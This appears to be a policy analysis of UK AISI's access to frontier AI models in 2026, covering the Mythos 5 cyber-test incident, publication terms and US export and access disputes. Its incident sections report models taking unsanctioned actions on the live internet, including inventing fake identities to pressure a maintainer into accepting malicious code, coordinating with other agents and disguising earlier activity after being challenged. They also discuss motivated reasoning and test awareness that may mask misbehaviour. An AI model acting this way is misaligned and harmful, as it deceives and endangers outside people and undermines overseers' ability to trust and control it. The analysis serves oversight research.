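The Seoul commitments cover part of this. Companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including during training where appropriate, and to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they cannot publish. But the companies assess the risks themselves and decide what is appropriate. The commitments also give AISI little claim to see American companies' internal models.

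Companies have reasons to resist outside tests at this stage. An unfinished model can change from week to week, so results quickly become outdated, and outside access raises the usual security concerns. Testers also have limited time. These are good objections to constant outside testing, but they are less persuasive against a test at a fixed point, such as when a company first lets a model do substantial research or gives it access to important internal systems.

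By December 2026, CAISI had tested some models that their developers had not released. California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not give officials a right to test those models.

Some models are now neither fully internal nor fully public, because companies restrict their release. Google gave Argon first to vetted defenders, and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations. These restrictions reduce the chance of misuse, but independent researchers can't buy access and check the company's results, as they could with Gemini 2.5 Pro from its first day.

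The largest gap is still the models that companies use only internally. Neither NIST nor the British government publishes a full list of the models it has tested, so outsiders can't tell how many powerful models companies are using that no government has tested.

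## The Mythos 5 test incident and who decides what is published

In July 2026, one of AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went badly wrong. AISI then had to tell the public about faults in Anthropic's model and in its own work, while relying on Anthropic for much of the evidence. Both organisations later published long analyses of the incident, so outsiders can compare what each knew, concluded and disclosed.

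### AISI's account of August 4

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability. AISI asked models to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range (a simulated computer network). It ran this challenge 122 times, with seven models and two ranges. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

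In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

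Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of its 35. If those ten runs had been distributed at random among the two models' 78 runs, the chance of GPT-5.6 Sol having at most one would have been less than 2%. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their runs, but they had only 44 between them. A model that misbehaved 5% of the time would have about a one in ten chance of completing 44 runs without misbehaving.

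The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind. The nine bad runs are therefore weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine independent runs would be.

AISI's choices contributed to the incident. It allowed internet access, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (their filters against hacking), and did not tell the models to avoid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with the faulty instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

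AISI was also slow to notice the behaviour, which began on July 25. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the test, and general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic only on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

AISI argued that these mistakes did not fully explain what happened, because in some runs the model behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI had an interest in that conclusion, since it shifts some of the blame from the test's design to the model. Anthropic had the opposite interest, so its findings are a useful check on AISI's.

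### What the October reports found

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of how far Mythos 5's alignment was at fault. AISI's analysis is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). AISI's researchers could read the full written reasoning of every model they studied, including OpenAI's, so they could compare rival companies' models. Anthropic concentrated on the nine Mythos 5 runs and examined one of them in depth.

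UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if neither had known the other's findings.

A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so during long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. For its main experiment, AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The researchers then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and would harm anyone.

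With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly ruled out attacking, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

This gap between answers and actions is more informative than the model's written reasoning alone. Mythos 5 often wrote that its target was simulated, which is a reasonable first guess in a hacking exercise. If that guess had caused the attacks, strong evidence against it should have made them rarer, but they became rarer only when the researchers added the explicit prohibition.

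AISI calls the likely cause "motivated reasoning", which distorts the evidence to support a conclusion that lets the model finish its task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human using such an assistant would have the same file. AISI's researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers made the list themselves, so another team might count differently.

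Anthropic had reached a similar view in September when it assessed four separate incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during another partner's tests. In July, it had described three of them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. AISI had been more careful in August, saying it could not yet be certain what the model had understood.

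In the other four incidents, according to Anthropic, Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence of its actions. In AISI's test, one agent offered to work with others, and Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Anthropic therefore learned something new about its own model from AISI's test, though partly because AISI had set the test up badly.

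To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
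| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. Opus 5.5 usually wrote that an attack would be wrong or against the rules. GPT-5.5 usually wrote that an attack would not work, so a more capable version with the same inclinations might find one that does. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

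### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped. AISI could not rule out that the newer models attacked less because they recognised that they were in an alignment test.

AISI bases its doubt on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, much less often than the newer Anthropic models. When AISI asked the models afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 was also much less likely than the newer models to identify it as an alignment test.

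For test awareness alone to bring Mythos 5.1's attack rate down to 0.3%, the model would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. This rough calculation assumes that it has the same inclinations as Mythos 5, attacking in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and that it never attacks when it does. If it suspected a test in half of runs, it would still attack in 30% of all runs.

Other evidence suggests such constant suspicion is unlikely, though the comparison is loose. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 35% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1. At that rate, awareness alone would reduce attacks only from 60% to 39%. But a simulated hacking challenge may be easier to recognise as a test than Anthropic's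 audits, and a model can become more cautious without being sure it is being tested.

Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but it did not appear in every setting. In AISI's replications of the original incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack in those situations, which AISI thought might be partly due to its greater awareness. Anthropic's September tests had similar results. In one simulated challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30%.

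Anthropic also had evidence that AISI lacked. It examined its training data and training-run records and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. When it added more alignment exercises to training, biased reasoning fell on a test it had kept separate from that training. Such an experiment can distinguish the effects of better training from a model's improved ability to recognize tests, because the developer can change one part of the training and compare the results. However, the experiment measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and Anthropic offered its explanation as a hypothesis.

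### What AISI could not have established alone

AISI could write most of its August report without Anthropic because the events had happened on AISI's machines and it had the logs. GitHub, the website that hosted the open-source project, also confirmed that some of the activity had broken GitHub's rules. AISI published the report a week after discovering the incident.

It could not have run the test without permission, because ordinary customers cannot switch off the cyber classifiers. The October analysis depended on the companies even more. Järviniemi and colleagues needed continued access to Mythos 5, access to newer models for comparison, and each model's full reasoning instead of a summary. They describe the reasoning as crucial to understanding the incident. Without it, they would have seen the attacks but not the bad arguments Mythos 5 wrote to justify them.

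They also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations, including the tests of Opus 5. There is no evidence that this favoured Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 did worst. AISI could check this by repeating some of the simulations with another developer's model running them.

AISI could not establish what in training had caused the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked information about the training process and called their evidence relatively indirect. They could not explain why Mythos 5 gave good answers to direct questions but did not act accordingly during a long task.

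AISI also could not find out how often such incidents happen inside Anthropic, because no outsider could search for them without the company's records. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged, and found no further case as serious as the four it had disclosed. An outside check still helped, because Anthropic had missed the fourth case in its original search and found it while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

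For once, however, the company also needed something from the government. AISI held the transcripts of the July runs, and Anthropic said it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more about the incident, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The two then agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and a larger group read versions with sensitive information removed. A tester has some leverage when it holds evidence that a developer wants, but it would be risky to rely on accidents for that leverage.

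The incidents also gave developers a reason to tighten the terms of access. Anthropic announced requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI stopped allowing open internet access by default in its cyber tests. Both changes make another accident less likely, but Anthropic's requirements also give it another condition to impose on testers.

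### What AISI publishes and on what terms

AISI describes its job as finding problems, understanding them and sharing what it learns so that others can address them before more capable systems come into use. This general commitment to openness sets no deadline for publishing and does not specify which results AISI must publish or whether a company may object to them.

AISI has become much more open about individual companies since its colour-coded results of 2024. By October 2026 it was publishing attack rates for eight named models from two competing companies. It still removed some details, with good reason, including the name of its test range and the identities of people the models had encountered.

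Less is known about what companies may do with a draft. The terms that Järviniemi and colleagues describe cover who could read the transcripts, but not whether Anthropic could comment on the text, ask for cuts or delay publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released leave this unclear too, because they cover only private testers.

METR has been more explicit about this. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. In October 2026, METR disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

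That review relied entirely on a report Anthropic had written, and METR expected different terms in future. For its investigation of the four Claude incidents, METR has much wider access, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. AISI is also giving METR its July transcripts for an independent review. Wider access makes the publication terms more important, because the more of a company's secrets a tester sees, the more the company can legitimately ask it to leave out.

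Companies can also influence what the public learns by summarising the findings themselves. The long executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 discusses how well the model can do AI research, but covers outside testing in a single sentence, which says the findings were "consistent with this determination". The sentence does not identify the tester, the test or the result, so readers cannot tell whether the testers strongly supported Anthropic's conclusion or merely found nothing to contradict it.

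OpenAI gave AISI's work more space in the GPT-6 Astra card, though not in its shorter overview. A company can influence readers through such choices without having a veto over the testers, because it writes the document that most readers will see first.

A developer's summary can also mislead even if the developer reported its own tests honestly. Before the incident, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its alignment tests and better aligned than other developers' models. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8 and none for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's tests covered a wider range of behaviour than AISI's, and Anthropic did warn that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly to achieve a user's goal. It later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

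### Vetoes, corrections and self-censorship

A company has a veto if it can stop a tester from publishing a finding. It has a right to correct if it can see a draft and point out mistakes or secrets, but the tester decides what to publish. Testers censor themselves when they leave out or soften a finding without being told to, perhaps because they want access to the next model.

METR's disclosures show that companies have held vetoes over private testers, a restriction that also appears in some drug-trial contracts. They do not show that a company used one to suppress a result, and in the 2026 case Anthropic changed very little. But testers who know that a company can block their work may write a milder draft, even if the company never uses its veto. METR's assurance that its conclusions stayed the same covers only the period after it submitted the review to Anthropic.

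There is no comparable public evidence that companies can veto what UK AISI publishes, and its record makes a frequently used veto unlikely. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) states an OpenAI model's failure in its title. AISI also reported that in tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued an act of research sabotage already under way 7% of the time, about twice the rate of two older Claude models. A company with an unrestricted veto would have had an obvious reason to use it on these findings. Companies might still have a narrower right, for example to remove trade secrets.

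Corrections are easier to defend, because a developer may know that a tester used the wrong settings, and the public benefits if the developer points this out before publication. Anthropic and AISI discussed their findings while they worked, which gave each a chance to catch the other's mistakes. They still did not agree on the point that mattered most to Anthropic's reputation, because AISI declined to credit Anthropic's training for the improvement in newer models.

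Some requests would be hard to classify. If Anthropic had asked AISI to mention that the newer models attacked less often, the statement would have been accurate and relevant, but also good publicity for Anthropic.

Self-censorship is the hardest of the three to detect because it need not leave any record. AISI had access that it could lose. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that on July 8 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was receiving early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Four weeks later, AISI published its account of the July incident.

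That decision is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The malicious code had appeared on a public website, a member of the public had already examined it, and AISI had to notify GitHub and the people affected. Keeping the incident quiet would have been difficult, and very damaging if someone else had revealed it. The findings on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview are better evidence because outsiders would otherwise have known little about the tests that produced them.

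The timing of the October report is also reassuring. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to AISI first, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The order of events does not show that the August report caused Anthropic to do this, but AISI then had an obvious reason to be agreeable. It still published Mythos 5's poor results and questioned the most flattering explanation for the good results of that model's successors.

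All of this evidence comes from findings that AISI published, so it cannot rule out that AISI left a particular result unpublished. Even if AISI did, a company would not necessarily be responsible, because a government can also hold back its testers' reports, as the US government did with CAISI's.

METR's disclosure about Anthropic was only a few sentences long. AISI could attach a similar one to each of its reports, stating who saw the draft, what they could block and what changed as a result. It could cover ministers and officials as well as companies. This would help readers tell a veto from a correction without revealing trade secrets, though it would not expose self-censorship.

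## How Britain lost and regained early access in 2026

AISI makes its access agreements with companies, but most of those companies are American, and in 2026 the US government twice restricted what they could share with foreigners. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

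Several of the Anthropic models have similar names, and some press reports confuse them. AISI published test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. ITPro mistakenly wrote that the model AISI had received that month was Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came later and was the model in the July test incident, and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic also sells "Fable" models to the general public. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), but Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do sensitive work that Fable 5.1 blocks.

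### The June export order

On June 12 the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, claiming there was a jailbreak risk. Anthropic complied but suggested the problem was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", ITPro reported. Such a jailbreak gets a model to answer only a few forbidden requests, rather than almost any.

By the end of 2025, AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, so the same reasoning could have justified restricting almost any frontier model. The government may have thought these two models were so capable that a common flaw became dangerous.

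The order in effect banned foreign users from both models. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, perhaps because it couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign. AISI's staff would also have lost access, unless Anthropic made an exception for testers.

Any interruption to AISI's access was short, since by July 25 it was running Mythos 5 in the tests that went wrong. Around the end of July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the journalist Paul Sandle that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model.

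The US government had stopped Anthropic from selling two of its best models abroad. It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered American officials expanded early access. Anthropic's testing agreement with the government was voluntary, but the company gave more access to get the models back on sale. Britain had no comparable leverage over an American company.

By mid-July American officials were also approving who could use the most restricted models. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar one called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

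### September's launches and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and gave it only to some American organisations. It did not give AISI the model beforehand, although it had given it to comparable American organisations, according to a Financial Times story cited by ITPro. Anthropic did not explain the decision to ITPro. In its launch announcement, it said it was working with the US government to offer the model to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

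On Thursday of the same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand. The Cabinet Office cited that test when reporters asked about Mythos 5.1. It could truthfully say that AISI was still testing the newest models, even though a leading developer had just left AISI out.

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to AISI.

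The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Its head, Sean Cairncross, was one of the two White House officials the commerce secretary had invited to help manage CAISI. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on September 25. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

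Reports differ on how forceful the White House was. Stan wrote that it "asked" the companies to stop sharing, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it "ordered" them to. The difference matters legally because a company can refuse a request, but refusing would have been risky. Anthropic had seen in June what the government could do to its sales, and both companies needed official approval for their restricted programmes.

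### Whether the request was standing policy

A senior administration official told Politico that the reason for the request was that "they're American companies", and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That second statement is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier.

The official may have meant that the United States tests each model before its allies do. The administration gives this explanation itself, and it fits the request, which applied only until American testers had finished. It also fits Mythos 5, which AISI tested after a US government review. It would fit Astra if the American tests ended before the British ones began, but the public accounts of Astra's testing don't give that order. Mythos 5.1 is a problem for this explanation because AISI still had to wait after Anthropic had given the model to American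 organisations.

The policy may also have been new, and the official may have exaggerated its age. Butcher supports this by dating the order to September, which could have been just after AISI tested Astra. But Butcher also writes that the order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Any test before a September 1 launch would have been in August, so a September order came too late to explain why AISI missed that test. If the order came in August, OpenAI either had an exemption for Astra or ignored the order.

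Officials may also have treated the restricted models differently from those for general sale. Anthropic's announcement supports this explanation, because the company said it was working with the government on who else could have Mythos 5.1. CNBC's July report about the partner lists also supports it. OpenAI was about to release Astra publicly, so it might not have needed the same approval. Ticong objects that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and AISI still tested it. However, AISI might have gained access to Mythos 5 before officials began approving each partner, and then kept it.

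Some British officials initially blamed the companies, telling the Financial Times that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 could be part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic also had reasons for caution. In August it had paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls after its models attacked real systems during tests. But nobody involved has publicly given that as the reason for leaving AISI out, and Politico's later report makes a decision by Anthropic alone less likely.

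The best explanation is probably that officials first controlled access to restricted models, then extended the rule to all new models during September. This would explain Mythos 5.1, Astra and the request that Politico reported, and it assumes only that the official was speaking loosely about "every" model. The date of the White House's first request would help to confirm or refute it, but none of these reports gives that date.

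### The American security argument and the British reply

The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

There is a reasonable argument for this. If American defenders get a model that can find unknown software flaws a few weeks before anyone else, they can repair some of the flaws before an attacker finds them. Each additional organisation with access also adds some risk of theft or accident, particularly when it uses a version without safeguards. AISI had itself demonstrated the risk of accidents in July. On October 1 it published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and "the work that remains".

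The argument is much stronger for Mythos 5.1 than for a model that goes on general sale. Once a company sells a model to the public, potential attackers can use it too, so keeping it from AISI protects American networks only from what AISI might do with a version that has fewer safeguards. The argument also doesn't require AISI to wait until American defenders have finished testing. AISI could start a few days after them, and both would still have time to report flaws before the launch.

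Delaying AISI's access also hurts Americans, because they use the same models. AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, and Ticong notes that Anthropic had changed its defences in response to AISI's earlier findings. If AISI doesn't test a model before launch, faults it would have found could reach American customers too.

The British government publicly argued for cooperation and did not criticise the US government. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. British officials were more worried in private. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models.

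The Cabinet Office's reply is true but doesn't address the American argument, which was about who should get access first. A better reply would be that Britain has networks to protect too. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so if only American defenders get early access, British organisations have no time to prepare before the model is released. An ally could reasonably ask to share that access or, failing that, to learn which flaws the American testers had found.

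### What AISI received, and when

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Reuters' account of the story, carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher adds that the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI in September, so either the original request was broader than Politico reported or the Telegraph was describing AISI's access in general.

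The story appeared the day before Narayan gave a speech calling for AI companies to strengthen their security. The credit given to his lobbying may be fair, but it was also convenient for him. Neither Reuters nor Butcher reported what Britain had offered in return. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The 17-day figure for the interruption is the time between Politico's story on September 24 and the Telegraph's on October 11. Those are the dates when the newspapers reported two decisions, not when the decisions were made or when AISI received a model. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story, and the Telegraph's story, as Reuters and Butcher relayed it, did not identify any model that AISI had received.

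The tests themselves are better evidence.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | When AISI is known to have had it | First published AISI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | After launch, by October 23 | October 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Before launch | September 3, in OpenAI's system card |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | By October 23 | October 23 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Unknown | None listed by October 26 |
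| GPT-6.2 Astra | About November 17 | November 10 to 13, before launch | December 1 |

AISI's October 23 analysis of the July incident included results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The researchers could read both models' full written reasoning, so Anthropic must have given them more access than a customer would get. Because the experiments took time to run and write up, the researchers may have had both models before the Telegraph's story, and perhaps while the White House request was still in force. That would not necessarily have broken the request, which allowed sharing a model once American officials had tested it.

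The clearest evidence of restored pre-release access came a month later. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. That was 68 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the previous model that AISI is known to have tested before launch.

The interruption may have been shorter than ten weeks. AISI could have tested other models before release without announcing it, and the companies may have had nothing ready to test for some of that time. But the interruption was longer than 17 days, because AISI missed a launch on September 1 and probably missed others on September 22.

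After the reversal, the companies could share models again but were not required to. The memoranda that Britain signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 had not prevented the interruption, because they are not legally binding and the US government is not a party to them. The technology pact with Washington had not prevented it either. Narayan had told Sandle in the summer that the government would consider regulation if it seemed likely to help, and after the dispute, ministers began to pursue a bill.

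### What the interruption cost AISI's research

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI certainly could not test before launch. Fable 5.1, a product for the general public, uses the same underlying model, so AISI also lost the chance to examine that model in advance through Mythos 5.1. AISI could buy access to Fable 5.1 after launch like any other customer, but only with the safeguards in place.

AISI was used to much more access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. Ticong points out that a review after launch can still find problems, but that AISI then misses the period when a company can most easily change its safeguards.

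AISI probably had no access to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before launch either. The evidence is weaker, because it comes from press reports about the White House request and neither company confirmed it to Kelly. Anthropic's summary of its Opus 5.5 system card mentions outside testing but does not identify the testers, who could have been American or private.

The results that AISI did publish came late. Its findings on Mythos 5.1 appeared 52 days after the model's launch, and those on Opus 5.5 after 31 days. The findings were also narrow, because the researchers used the newer models only for comparison with Mythos 5. The researchers did not assess, for instance, whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or how well their safeguards worked.

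The AI Security Institute (AISI) published separate cyber evaluations of Mythos Preview in April and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Its dated list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes no separate evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna up to October 26. AISI doesn't publish everything it does, so it may have tested these models without releasing the results.

The delay probably mattered most for Mythos 5.1. American organisations had been using it for seven weeks when AISI published its doubts about how much the model had improved on Mythos 5. If AISI had received the model in August, it might have raised those doubts before the launch.

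Those organisations had some warning. By September 10, Anthropic had published its own assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions, though less often than Mythos 5. But they had no outside tester's view of why these actions had become less frequent.

AISI's other research continued. It published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on September 28, four days after Politico's story, and two studies of biological AI tools in October. It had also cooperated well with American testers at CAISI shortly before the dispute. In July the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that they could study without an American company's permission.

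### The December report on GPT-6.2 Astra

On December 1 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first known results from a pre-release test since the reversal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on AISI's hardest cyber range. *Zero Energy* simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

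In April Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, an easier AISI range that represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI had deliberately left a route for the attacker to find in that range, but not in *Zero Energy*, where a model had to find its own.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
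| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which is a strong result but doesn't prove that it would always succeed. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI reported that both Astra models succeeded by forming and testing hypotheses about the network and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said AISI had expected the range, which took five months to build, to remain unsolved for much longer.

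The conditions favoured the attacker. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's cyber team, reports that the team switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the product that customers use. Nobody defended the network during the attacks. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

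A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold. This weakens AISI's conclusion that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that rating is the ability to plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The test is good evidence for most of such an attack but not for the initial break-in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

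AISI's agreement with OpenAI's rating is less suspicious than such agreement usually is, because OpenAI had given its own model the most severe rating available. AISI still needed OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards.

Thesis9 reported that OpenAI told the Guardian it later launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. It is unclear how much AISI's test influenced those measures. AISI finished on November 13 and OpenAI published the system card on November 17, which gave the company four days to respond to the complete results, though it could have received early findings during the test.

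The short testing period could also affect what AISI finds in slower models. Four days were enough for GPT-6.2 Astra, which typically succeeded in less than a day, as long as AISI ran several attempts at once. A model as slow as GPT-6 Astra would typically need almost two of the four days to succeed once, leaving little time to fix a fault and start again. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

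*Zero Energy* also can't yet show how OpenAI's models compare with those of its rivals, because AISI tested no Anthropic or Google model on it. AISI did not give lack of access as the reason, and said only that it expected to test other laboratories' models in the future. It had already used Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in October. But the Telegraph reported that month that AISI would again receive unreleased models from all three companies, and the December results confirm this only for OpenAI.

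## What the European Union and other governments could obtain

AISI published test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model. Most other governments were asking for access that spring. Anthropic had given the model mainly to American companies through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before other models with similar hacking capabilities appeared.

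These governments mostly wanted to use Mythos, whereas AISI wanted to study it. A Glasswing partner uses the model to find and fix flaws in its own software. This teaches the partner something about the model's hacking ability, but the partner doesn't need early access, a version that answers any request, or the model's full reasoning. When the EU, Japan and Canada announced their access to Mythos, they mentioned none of these.

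### Who asked for Mythos, and who got it

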